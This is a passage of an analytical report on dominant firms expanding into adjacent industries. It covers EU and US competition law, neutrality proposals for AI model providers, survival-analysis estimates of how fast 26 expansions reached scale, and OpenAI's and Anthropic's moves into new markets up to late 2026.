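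Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the FTC when it sued Amazon, proposed a similar rule for online platforms in 2019. She argued that a dominant platform that competes with its own business customers has a lasting reason to mistreat them. A regulator can order it to treat them fairly, but then has to spend years detecting small changes in rankings or fees. A ban on competing removes the reason, and ownership is easier to check than fair treatment.

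Separation kept dominant firms out of an industry more completely than any other measure in the record. The regional Bell companies had almost no long-distance customers in areas where they lacked permission to sell the service, even though they had millions of local customers.

The main objection to keeping dominant firms out of adjacent markets is that it also prevents expansions that customers want. When Amazon began selling the same products as its merchants, many merchants left, but buyers paid less for shipping. It is also hard to say where a software platform ends and a separate product begins. Internet Explorer was a separate program in 1995, but few people today would want a computer without a browser.

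### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union chose conduct rules that apply in advance. The Digital Markets Act lists services such as search engines, app stores and browsers, and sets rules for their largest providers, called gatekeepers. For example, gatekeepers may not rank their own products above similar ones from rivals or combine personal data from different services without consent. The Commission doesn't need to show that a particular practice harmed anyone to enforce these rules.

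Enforcement under the EU's Digital Markets Act has been much faster than an antitrust case. The European Commission proposed the law in December 2020 and named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and they had to comply by March 2024. The Commission then opened investigations into Apple and Meta and fined both 13 months later, whereas the Google Shopping case took almost seven years to reach a decision.

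The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts seven gatekeepers and 23 services. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into breaches. Two had ended in fines, one had ended after Apple changed its practices, and four were still open. The review reports that smaller browsers gained users after phones began offering a choice of browsers, and that more than 40 companies were using new rights to receive customers' data. The Commission was assessing its own law, and these examples show that some firms benefited, but not whether prices fell or products improved overall.

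The most serious objection is that a fixed list of duties will sometimes forbid things that help users. The Commission concedes that services may become less well integrated, and some gatekeepers want the law abolished because of its costs. The Commission answers that only a handful of very large companies bear those costs, and that separate lawsuits would have cost more and taken longer. It is probably right, but it doesn't account for the products that companies may withhold from Europe.

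Politics can also delay enforcement. In response to the review, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, cited reports that the Commission was delaying decisions because it feared retaliation from the Trump administration.

The EU's Digital Markets Act is a fast tool, but it reached cloud computing late. In November 2025 the Commission began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. The services had not met the law's numerical thresholds for users and revenue, so the Commission relied on their position as the two largest providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). It designated both on 8 December 2026, as Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026) reported. The companies have six months to comply,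 so Amazon will face the new duties in about June 2027, about 19 months after the investigation began and 21 years after it started selling cloud services.

### When an AI developer competes with its customers

An AI developer may sell access to its model to a start-up and then launch a product that competes with the start-up's. The developer could charge the start-up more, slow down its service or cut off its access, as Anthropic did to Windsurf in 2025. American antitrust law gives the start-up little protection.

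The main precedent is *Trinko* (2004), in which the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law does not generally require even a monopolist to help its competitors. A customer of one of Verizon's rivals had complained that Verizon gave the rival poor access to its local telephone network. The Court reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment and would leave judges to set prices and terms. Congress had already ordered Verizon to open its network, and a regulator was enforcing that order, so the Court saw little need to add an antitrust duty.

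The Court left a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen. One company owned three of the town's four ski mountains, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival any tickets, even at full price. Because the company gave up sales for no good business reason, the Court concluded that it was trying to harm its competitor.

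A start-up that had paid an AI developer $10 million a year until the developer cut it off could make a similar argument. It would first have to show that the developer had a monopoly, and American courts usually look for a market share of about two-thirds or more. Anthropic had the largest share of business spending on access to AI models in 2025, at about 40%, against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited by Ramzanali and Rajan. The developer could also say that it needed the computing capacity for other customers. Either problem would probably defeat the claim.

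Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) also concludes that current law offers start-ups little help, but notes that they can usually switch to another model, including cheap Chinese ones that anyone can run. Switching becomes harder if all three leading developers refuse to serve competitors. Antitrust law would offer little help then either, because each developer would be making its own choice and none would be a monopolist.

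### Proposals for a neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, propose a law to fill the gap. A developer that sells access to its model would have to treat similar customers alike in price, speed and quality, and could not favour its own products. It could still charge more for faster service if the terms were open to everyone, and it could refuse customers for reasons such as fraud, security or links to hostile states. American law has long placed similar duties on railways and telephone companies, and fourteenth-century English courts required innkeepers to serve travellers.

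They consider four ways to introduce the rule: a new law, an FTC regulation, a court order at the end of an antitrust case, or voluntary promises by developers. They prefer a law because companies have little reason to restrain themselves, lawsuits would have to deal with one developer at a time, and a regulation would certainly face a challenge in court.

The proposal would apply whether or not a developer dominates the market, and critics could reasonably call that premature. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues that cheaper training methods let small companies compete with the leaders. The leading developer has also lost ground quickly, with OpenAI's share of business spending on model access falling from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later. If the government had sued OpenAI as the market leader at the end of 2023, a case of median length would end around September 2028.

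Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short-lived leaders can do as much damage as a permanent one. A developer that is far ahead for six months could use that time to win the market for some application and keep it after other models catch up. This is possible, but they cite no case where it has happened.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a narrower version that would apply only where customers would find it costly to switch, the developer's model was clearly better than close substitutes, and the developer was expanding into its customers' markets. The developer would then have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, keep records of how its model chooses between outside tools, and offer similar buyers similar terms.

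Besanson and Celani also suggest a way to check whether a developer serves its own products faster than rivals' products. An auditor would send the same kinds of request from the same region and price tier, and compare how long the slowest ones take. For example, if 95% of requests from the developer's own coding tool finish within 2 seconds, but a rival's take up to 2.4 seconds, the gap is 20%. Besanson and Celani give 15%, sustained over seven days, as an example of a gap that the developer should have to explain. The cause could be innocent, since a developer's own tool may simply run closer to the model. Nobody has yet tried the test on a real developer, and measuring the developer's own products would require its cooperation.

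### Open inquiries

The European Commission decided in April 2026 not to amend the Digital Markets Act for AI, but the existing law could still cover some AI services. It already lists virtual assistants, and the Commission says in its *DMA Review* that it will assess whether some AI services belong in that category. If a chatbot were included, its developer would have six months to comply. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, instead read the decision as a refusal to cover generative AI.

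In December 2025 the European Commission also opened two antitrust investigations concerning AI, one into Google's use of other people's online content for its AI and the other into Meta's decision to bar rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. By April 2026 it had sent Meta further charges in support of interim measures, which would force Meta to readmit the assistants while the case continues. These measures could bring relief within months instead of years. In January 2026 the Commission opened two more proceedings, under the Digital Markets Act, to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI services and share its search data.

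None of these inquiries concerns a developer that refused to sell its model to a competitor. In the United States, the FTC studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers and found that one cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve its partner, a large AI developer. The FTC published the findings in a January 2025 staff report, which carries no penalty.

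## How fast the expansions were, taken together

Eighteen of the twenty-six entries reached scale, meaning a place among the industry's top three suppliers, and seven ended without reaching it. The remaining entry, Amazon's health care business, is still running but outside the top three, so it is censored. The pooling and all rates calculated from it are this report's own, based on the dates in the case tables.

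The table below sorts the entries by the time from launch to scale. Durations are differences between calendar years, so an entry that launched and reached scale in the same year counts as zero, and any figure can be off by almost a year. "Digital" covers software, online services, devices and media. "Regulated" covers services that officials could forbid a firm to sell, and "physical" covers services that need equipment or vehicles wherever they are offered.

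| Entry | Type | Years from launch to scale | Years from commitment to scale | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, long distance | Regulated | 0 | 1 | – |
| AT&T, film and television | Digital | 0, by purchase | 2 | 2022 |
| Microsoft, web search | Digital | 0 | 2 | – |
| AT&T, radio | Physical | 1 | 1 | 1926 |
| Microsoft, Internet Explorer | Digital | 1 | 1 | – |
| Tencent, WeChat Pay | Regulated | 1 | 1 | – |
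| Microsoft, Xbox | Digital | 1 | 2 | – |
| Microsoft, Teams | Digital | 1 | 2 | – |
| Google, Chrome | Digital | 1 | 3 | – |
| Amazon, cloud computing | Digital | 1 | 4 | – |
| Google, Waymo | Physical | 1 | 10 | – |
| Google, Android | Digital | 2 | 5 | – |
| Alibaba, payments and savings | Regulated | 3 | 4 | – |
| Microsoft, Windows Phone | Digital | 3 | 5 | 2017 |
| Microsoft, Azure | Digital | 4 | 6 | – |
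| Amazon, parcel delivery | Physical | 6 | 7 | – |
| Google Cloud | Digital | 9 | 10 | – |
| Amazon, advertising | Digital | 10 | 10 | – |
| Amazon, health care | Regulated | Censored at 8 | Censored at 8 | – |
| Amazon, Fire Phone | Digital | Failed after 1 | Failed after 5 | 2015 |
| Verizon, online media | Digital | Failed after 6 | Failed after 6 | 2021 |
| Google+ | Digital | Failed after 8 | Failed after 9 | 2019 |
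| AT&T, computers | Digital | Failed after 12 | Failed after 14 | 1996 |
| Google Fiber | Physical | Failed after 14 | Failed after 16 | 2026 |
| Facebook, Libra | Regulated | Never launched | Failed after 4 | 2022 |
| Apple's car | Physical | Never launched | Failed after 10 | 2024 |

Google Fiber's exit is the majority sale that Alphabet agreed in March 2026.

Eleven of the eighteen successes came in the year of launch or the year after, and the other seven took between two and ten years. Three of the eighteen ended within about four years of reaching the top three, when AT&T left radio and later film and television, and Microsoft gave up Windows Phone.

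AT&T's computer business counts as a failure partly because NCR, which AT&T bought to rescue it, was only the fifth-largest American computer maker, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Is AT&T Able to 'Win the Peace'?*. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Poised to Reap Benefits From NCR Deal* (1992) had earlier reported that analysts who once doubted the deal were calling it a startling success, but the Los Angeles Times (1995) later described it as AT&T's biggest failure. Waymo and Amazon's health care business could also look very different in a few years.

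### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The eighteen successes took 2.5 years on average, but that figure has survivorship bias because it leaves out the expansions that didn't succeed. A Guardian journalist made a similar mistake in 2013 by estimating how long Google's products last from 39 that Google had closed, which had an average life of 1,459 days. *Predicting Google closures* collected 350 products, of which 227 were still running, and estimated a median life of 2,824 days, almost twice as long. Part of the gap comes from the larger collection and from comparing a median with an average, but much of it comes from including the products that were still running.

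That median came from the Kaplan–Meier method, a statistical method devised for patients whose outcomes are only partly known. The calculation starts with all 24 entries that launched. For each year in which some entries reached scale, it takes the share of the remaining entries that did so and subtracts it from one. Multiplying the results up to a given year gives the share still short of scale.

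Three of the 24 entries reached scale in the year they launched, and eight more did so the following year. By then, 11 of the 24 (45.8%) had reached scale.

Up to this point the method gives the same answer as counting 11 successes out of 24. The multiplication becomes useful once a censored case drops out. Amazon's health care business counts among the remaining entries for its first eight years, then leaves the calculation because its later results aren't known yet. The estimate still uses those eight years.

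### Why a closed business is not a censored case

A closed business counts as a failure and stays in the calculation, unlike a censored case. Removing a case assumes that it still has the same chance of success as the cases that remain. That is reasonable for Amazon's health care business but wrong for the Fire Phone, which Amazon no longer sells.

Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, call an event like this a competing risk, because it prevents the event of interest or changes its chance of happening. In medical research, this happens when a patient dies of a cause other than the one being studied. Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, give an example with five hip-replacement patients. One dies after three years, one needs a new implant after five, one dies after seven, and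 two are well after ten. If the first death counts as censored, only four patients remain when the implant fails, so the estimated risk of failure is one in four, although one implant in five failed.

The simplest correction is to keep every closed business among those that have not reached scale, permanently. The table compares the results of doing this with the results of treating closures as censored:

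| Years since launch | Entries not yet at scale | Reached scale that year | Share at scale | Share if closures were censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 3 | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 21 | 8 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 58% | 59% |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 63% | 64% |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 67% | 68% |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 71% | 76% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 76% | 84% |

Therefore, 58% of launched entries were at scale after three years, 63% after five and 76% after ten. Satagopan and colleagues describe a slightly more elaborate correction, which gives 77% after ten years.

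The 84% in the last column is impossible. Eighteen of the 24 launched entries reached scale, and only Amazon's health care business could still reach it, so the share cannot exceed 19 in 24, or 79%. The error grows with time because closures accumulate. Ranstam and colleagues similarly found, in a Danish register of 84,843 hip replacements, that treating deaths as censored raised the estimated failure rate from 4.1% to 4.3% after five years and from 7.2% to 8.5% after ten.

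The ten-year figure is the least certain of the three because only seven entries remained in the ninth year. Each success after that added about five percentage points to the figure.

Reaching scale also took much less time than making money. Microsoft's Xbox took one year to reach the top three and about seven to make an annual profit. Microsoft's search engine took zero years and about ten, and Google Cloud took nine and about fourteen. Biggadike's average time to profit was eight years.

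### What five cases can establish

Digital products did better than the other two types:

| Type | Entries | Reached scale | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital products | 16 | 12 | 75% | 50%–90% |
| Regulated services | 5 | 3 | 60% | 22%–88% |
| Physical networks | 5 | 3 | 60% | 22%–88% |
| All | 26 | 18 | 69% | 50%–83% |

This table includes the two entries that never launched. Amazon's health care business counts as not having reached scale.

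The intervals come from a beta-binomial calculation, which estimates the range of underlying success rates that could plausibly have produced the count. If the true rate for physical networks were 60%, the chance of exactly three successes in five entries would be 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 35%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose which three succeed. At a true rate of 30% the chance would be 13%, and at 80% it would be 20%. The count fits 60% best, but it is only weak evidence against 30% or 80%.

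The calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then weights each rate by how likely the observed count would be at that rate. The interval is the middle 95% of the result. For three successes in five, it runs from 22% to 88%, and the best forecast for the next entry of the same type is (3 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 57%. For digital products, the forecast is 13 ÷ 18, or 72%.

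On these numbers, there is still about a one-in-four chance that the true success rate is higher for physical networks than for digital products. The grouping is also debatable. Waymo needs permits as well as cars, so it could count as a regulated service instead of a physical network. Regulated services would then have four successes in six (interval 29% to 90%) and physical networks two in four (15% to 85%).

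Statisticians have proposed more than 55 formulas for such intervals. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) compared eleven of them using a score that penalises wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. The equal-weight version used here was among the best, although the Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption, did better when very high and very low rates mattered most. Brown, Cai and DasGupta's table of limits based on the Jeffreys prior gives 50% to 84% for 18 successes in 26, almost the same as above. For the 14 of 24 launched entries that reached scale within three years, it gives 39% to 76%.

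All these intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats entries by the same firm as independent, yet all six of Microsoft's entries reached scale. Ranstam and colleagues warn about the same problem with patients who have had both hips replaced.

### What fast entries had in common

Most of the firms already dealt with the people they hoped to sell to, so that alone cannot explain why some entries were faster.

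A more important factor seems to be whether the new product was built into, or added to, something customers already used. Eight of the launched entries were. Microsoft bundled Internet Explorer with Windows and Teams with Office, and made its search engine the browser's default. Verizon added long distance to its customers' telephone lines and bills. Alipay was part of paying on Taobao, and WeChat Pay was part of a messaging app. Amazon placed advertisements in its own search results, and Google tied Google+ to its other services.

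Six of these eight reached scale within three years. Amazon's advertising took ten years, and Google+ never got there. The table compares them with the other launched entries, and does the same for two other features:

| Feature | Launched entries | At scale within three years | At scale by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to a product customers already used | 8 | 6 (75%) | 7 (88%) |
| Sold separately | 16 | 8 (50%) | 11 (69%) |
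| Regulated or physical | 8 | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Digital | 16 | 9 (56%) | 12 (75%) |
| Began with or launched through a purchase | 4 | 2 (50%) | 2 (50%) |
| Developed internally | 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |

Adding a product to an existing one is plausibly an advantage, but these numbers don't prove it. Fourteen of the 24 launched entries reached scale within three years. If those fourteen were spread among the 24 at random, six or more would fall into a given group of eight about 23% of the time. Knowing that an entry succeeded also makes it easier to see this feature in it. Google+ is the best safeguard against that bias, because it had the feature and still failed.

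Permits and construction affected expansions before launch but made no visible difference afterward. Both entries that never launched, Libra and Apple's car, belong to the regulated and physical groups. Waymo took nine years from commitment to its first paid ride. The count for Verizon starts in 1999, so it omits the years from 1984 on when the 1982 settlement kept its predecessors out of long distance.

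The four slowest successes were Azure, parcel delivery, Google Cloud and Amazon's advertising. The two cloud services started years behind Amazon, and Amazon's advertising business faced Google and Facebook. Amazon had plenty of parcels to deliver, but it had to build the delivery network city by city. Some of the fastest entries had almost no established rivals. Internet Explorer and Teams each faced one, but bundling helped them overtake it.

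Buying a company was not clearly faster or slower than building a business. AT&T's purchase of Time Warner put AT&T in the top three at once, while Verizon's media purchases never did the same for Verizon. The sample includes only four purchases, too few to show much about this choice, and it isn't typical of how companies grow. *Scope, Scale and Concentration* (Hoberg and Phillips, 2023) found that American firms have widened their range of business over thirty years mainly through acquisitions and research, not capital spending.

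*Predicting Google closures* covers more cases, with 350 products, but they all come from one company and the outcome is closure rather than scale. Products that Google had acquired were 14% more likely to close at any given time than those it had built, but the plausible range ran from 31% less likely to 88% more likely, so the data did not settle whether acquired products closed faster. The result for social products was clearer: Google closed them at nearly twice the rate of others.

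### Changing the sample and the clock

Dropping one firm at a time shows how much the rates depend on each firm. The table below omits Apple and Facebook because neither launched its product, so dropping them doesn't change rates measured from launch.

| Entries counted | Number | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All launched entries | 24 | 58% | 63% | 76% |
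| Without AT&T and its successors | 19 | 58% | 63% | 81% |
| Without Microsoft | 18 | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| Without Amazon | 19 | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Without Google | 18 | 61% | 67% | 79% |
| Without Alibaba, or without Tencent | 23 | 57% | 61% | 75% |
| All entries, from commitment | 26 | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Doubtful scale dates counted as failures | 24 | 33% | 38% | 46% |

Microsoft affects the combined result most, because it has more successes than any other firm and no failures. Without it, only half of the launched entries reached scale within five years. Including Amazon makes the expansions look slower overall, since two of its three successes were among the slowest.

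The share of entries that reached scale within three years is 58% measured from launch but 35% measured from commitment. Half of all entries had reached scale within five years of commitment, while half of those that launched had done so within two years of launch. The figures differ because firms typically spent a year or two preparing to launch, and because the commitment figures include Libra and Apple's car, which never launched. Commitment dates are less reliable than launch dates because companies rarely announce when they decide something, and several of the dates are approximate.

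The last row of the table tests the definition of scale. Seven entries reached the top three in ways that might not have threatened an established industry. AT&T's film business got there through acquisition. Windows Phone, Chrome and Amazon's advertising ranked third with 3% to 5% of their markets. Amazon's cloud service, Waymo and AT&T's radio network led markets that barely existed. According to the FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941), AT&T first linked two stations in January 1923 and RCA made its first network broadcast that December, so only two companies were in the market that year.

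Counting all seven as failures is too harsh, because Chrome and Amazon's cloud service later led large markets, but it gives minimum rates of 38% after five years and 46% after ten. The change of definition lowers the five-year share by 25 percentage points, twice as much as leaving out Microsoft does.

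## What AI developers have entered so far

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had entered coding tools, advertising, consulting and other industries, and had signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nearly all of these moves were less than two years old, and only Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had clearly reached a large scale.

### Selling tools and doing the work

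A developer can sell tools to an industry or operate in it. In law, for example, a tool seller provides contract-review software to firms, while an operator takes on clients, advises them and is responsible for mistakes.

Suppose a client pays a law firm $3,000 to review some contracts, and the firm spends $100 of that on AI software. The software seller can earn at most $100. If it reviewed the contracts itself, it could collect the whole $3,000, but it would have to find clients, buy insurance, employ lawyers and compete with the firms that buy its software. Most American states would also forbid the business, because they allow only lawyers to own law firms.

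A company that sells tools may reach the top three in legal software and still have no share of legal services, so the two kinds of entry need separate forecasts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, puts the company under code 7372, the US government's category for packaged software, which makes Anthropic a tool seller by its own classification.

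The line between selling AI tools to an industry and operating in it is becoming harder to draw, because an AI agent that works alone for days does much of what an operator's staff would do, even if the customer still signs the result. The most practical test is whether the developer or the customer answers to the final client when the work is wrong.

### Coding tools

Programmers were already using Anthropic's Claude models through other companies' products before Anthropic released its own coding tool. These products included Microsoft's coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor, which ran largely on Claude. Anthropic released a trial version of its tool, Claude Code, in February 2025 and made it generally available that May.

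By early 2026, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, totaling more than 70%, according to CB Insights figures cited by Brookings. Claude Code had reached the top three in about a year. Its annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion less than a year after general release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Anthropic had an advantage over Cursor because it supplied the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer's monthly use costs Anthropic $60 to run and Anthropic charges other companies $150 for it. If Cursor and Anthropic each charged the programmer $100 a month, Cursor would lose $50 and Anthropic would keep $40. Cursor can avoid this disadvantage only by using cheaper models or building its own, and it has done some of both.

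OpenAI released a rival coding agent, Codex, in May 2025. It was not among the three leaders in the CB Insights figures.

### Legal, financial and design tools

Anthropic began selling a version of Claude for banks and investment firms in July 2025. Its plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, drew far more attention in early February 2026. A plugin consists mostly of written instructions and connections to other software. The legal plugin could check a contract against a company's usual terms and flag unusual clauses, but it didn't include a library of case law.

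Investors sold shares in companies that supply information to lawyers and financial firms. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters fell by about 16% and those in RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, by about 14%. Brookings thought the reaction was probably excessive, because most legal and financial firms will not write their own critical software and will want an outside supplier to check it.

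A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect and is weak evidence that customers have left. Growing use of Harvey, a start-up that sells AI software to law firms, is one sign that they hadn't. Semafor reported its president as saying that the number of tokens it processed (the fragments of text that models read and write) had risen 14-fold in six months. But tokens are a poor measure of sales, because newer agents use many more of them per task.

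In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Design, which makes slides and product mock-ups from a description and competes with the design-software company Figma. All these products are tools. Semafor noted that the main losers so far are software companies such as Harvey and Figma, and asked what would stop an AI developer from competing with law firms and design firms directly.

### Advertising, shopping, video and health

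OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in operating businesses itself, mostly around its chatbot, ChatGPT. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements to American users on its free and cheapest plans. It now sells advertising, as Google and Amazon do, and has a similar advantage, since people often ask a chatbot what to buy. But it is much smaller than the top three advertising sellers. OpenAI's total annual revenue was around $20 billion, less than a third of Amazon's advertising sales in 2025.

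Anthropic has never sold advertising and gave no sign in its prospectus that it plans to, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In February 2026, it promised to keep Claude ad-free.

OpenAI shrank or closed two other consumer businesses within months. One was Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, which let people buy from merchants inside ChatGPT and charged the merchants a fee. In March 2026, after reportedly signing up few merchants, OpenAI sent shoppers back to the merchants' own checkouts, though ChatGPT still helps people find products.

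The second was Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, which also launched in September 2025. A million people downloaded it in under five days. In March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Like Google+, Sora attracted users quickly, but most had little reason to stay.

In health care, OpenAI and Anthropic sell only tools. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a section of ChatGPT that can read a user's medical records, along with a version for hospitals, and Anthropic launched its own health-care product. Neither company employs doctors to treat patients, so they don't have the staffing costs that made Amazon's clinics expensive to expand.

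### Consulting and drug development

Many companies buy access to a model and then struggle to use it. In May 2026 OpenAI set up a separate deployment company, with about $4 billion from investors, to send engineers into client companies and rebuild their work around AI. It also bought Northslope, a firm that does this kind of work. Anthropic formed a similar business that month with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

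These businesses are operators in consulting, because clients pay for people's work. They will probably grow more slowly than software businesses, because the cost per client barely falls as they add clients. If each client needs three engineers for a year, 50 clients need 150 engineers and 500 need 1,500. One Medical similarly needs more doctors as it adds patients. But a deployment business can be worthwhile even at a loss if its clients then spend heavily on the developer's models, just as Google gains from giving away Chrome.

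Anthropic entered drug research in October 2025 by selling a version of Claude for laboratories. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees that used AI to design drugs, reportedly for about $400 million in shares. It has also bought Mithril Medicine. The purchases could improve Anthropic's tools or lead it to develop its own drugs. New drugs usually take ten years or more to reach patients, so any such drugs would not be on sale before the 2030s.

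Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set up in 2021, is a clearer example of an operator. It designs its own drugs and, since January 2024, has also worked on drugs for the pharmaceutical companies Eli Lilly and Novartis.

### Chips, data centres, energy and devices

Companies often announce far more upstream capacity than exists, and the AI developer often rents what is built. Capacity is usually given in gigawatts of electricity, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

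| Project | Announced | Built | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Stargate data centres | $500 billion over four years, January 2025 | First site, in Abilene, Texas, running since September 2025 | Partners; OpenAI rents capacity |
| OpenAI, its own chip | 10 gigawatts with Broadcom by the end of 2029, October 2025 | First installations planned for late 2026 | OpenAI designs it; others manufacture it |
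| OpenAI, energy | $500 million investment in the developer SB Energy, January 2026 | A 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas, planned | SB Energy; OpenAI has a minority stake |
| Anthropic, cloud capacity | Contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Running, with more to come | The suppliers; Anthropic rents |
| Anthropic Direct | Contracts from about September 2026 | At an early stage | Partners; Anthropic leases |

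OpenAI has scaled back several of its plans. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion of the Abilene site, and in April OpenAI paused a British project, citing energy costs and regulation. Brookings put OpenAI's planned spending at $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, but the company had already told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so the cut is smaller than the difference between them.

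Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), although press reports described it as a plan for Anthropic's own data centres. Anthropic will commit to long leases, which give it more control than ordinary cloud contracts, but it won't own most of what it uses.

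None of this computing counts as an entry for now, because it serves the developers' own needs, as Amazon's and Google's first chips did. It would count if OpenAI sold its chip to other companies or Anthropic rented spare capacity to them.

OpenAI's planned device counts as a move into an adjacent industry. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. In February 2026 OpenAI told a court that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. If customers have to buy the device in place of one they already like, OpenAI will face the problem that made the Fire Phone and Windows Phone fail.

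### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It had 5,300 employees and revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), its main plan is to make Claude capable of longer and more open-ended work, until millions of copies can do assignments that last weeks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core of the business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic said it must do to keep up with its rivals. If that works, Anthropic could enter many industries with one improved model instead of building a separate business for each.

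Published totals for the commitments range from $542 billion to about $895 billion. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, with $417 billion in contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion to $150 billion in contracts that start between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Forlini also described up to $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and a $125.2 billion lease for Anthropic Direct. Adding both to Forlini's count gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which may explain the gap between the two totals. Fortune reported that Anthropic put the figure at about $895 billion in an amended filing on 2 November.

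Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or $22.4 billion a year at that pace. The $895 billion of computing it has ordered would last 40 years at that rate, but the longest contracts run for only 20, so Anthropic has to grow several times larger to use it all.

Anthropic must pay for some of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, but its customers have made no matching commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and many of them can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to enter more industries, since each successful product helps use the capacity it has to pay for.

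Suppliers lend Anthropic part of the money. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of IOU, instead of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying in cash. If it deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

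In November Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, about 7% of Anthropic's commitments. The company also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

Anthropic does not publish profits for each product, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Code makes money. The company overall made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

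### Anthropic's risk statements

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that risk warnings fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence that the event is likely. Some of Anthropic's warnings, however, directly concern its expansion.

Three of Anthropic's largest suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. Anthropic warned that they could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders. It owes them at least $269 billion under existing contracts. These suppliers could foreclose Anthropic, much as Anthropic could foreclose a start-up that depends on Claude.

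Anthropic also warned that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the company using it, and whether contracts that limit Anthropic's liability would hold up in court. It added that people may be unable to check agents' work as fast as agents produce it. These problems would be worse for an operator, which owes the final client a correct result, than for a tool seller, which can try to leave that responsibility with its customer.

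The most serious warnings are about AI itself, which Anthropic said could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic doubted that the insurance industry could cover the damage from a severe enough incident. It also disclosed in the filing that the FTC had demanded information that October about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. The demand doesn't mean that Anthropic did anything wrong.

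### Why customers are uneasy

At a venture-capital event in 2026, someone asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of health care, why companies should trust Anthropic not to take their business. Mohiuddin said the question was fair because Anthropic builds both models and applications, but replied that Claude Code had not killed the coding companies Cursor or Replit and that Anthropic was not trying to replace markets.

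He was right about Cursor, which had as large a share as Claude Code in early 2026. But one surviving rival is weak evidence, particularly as coding tools were growing fast enough for several companies to do well. A company can also go back on a statement of intent if it needs new revenue to pay for its computers.

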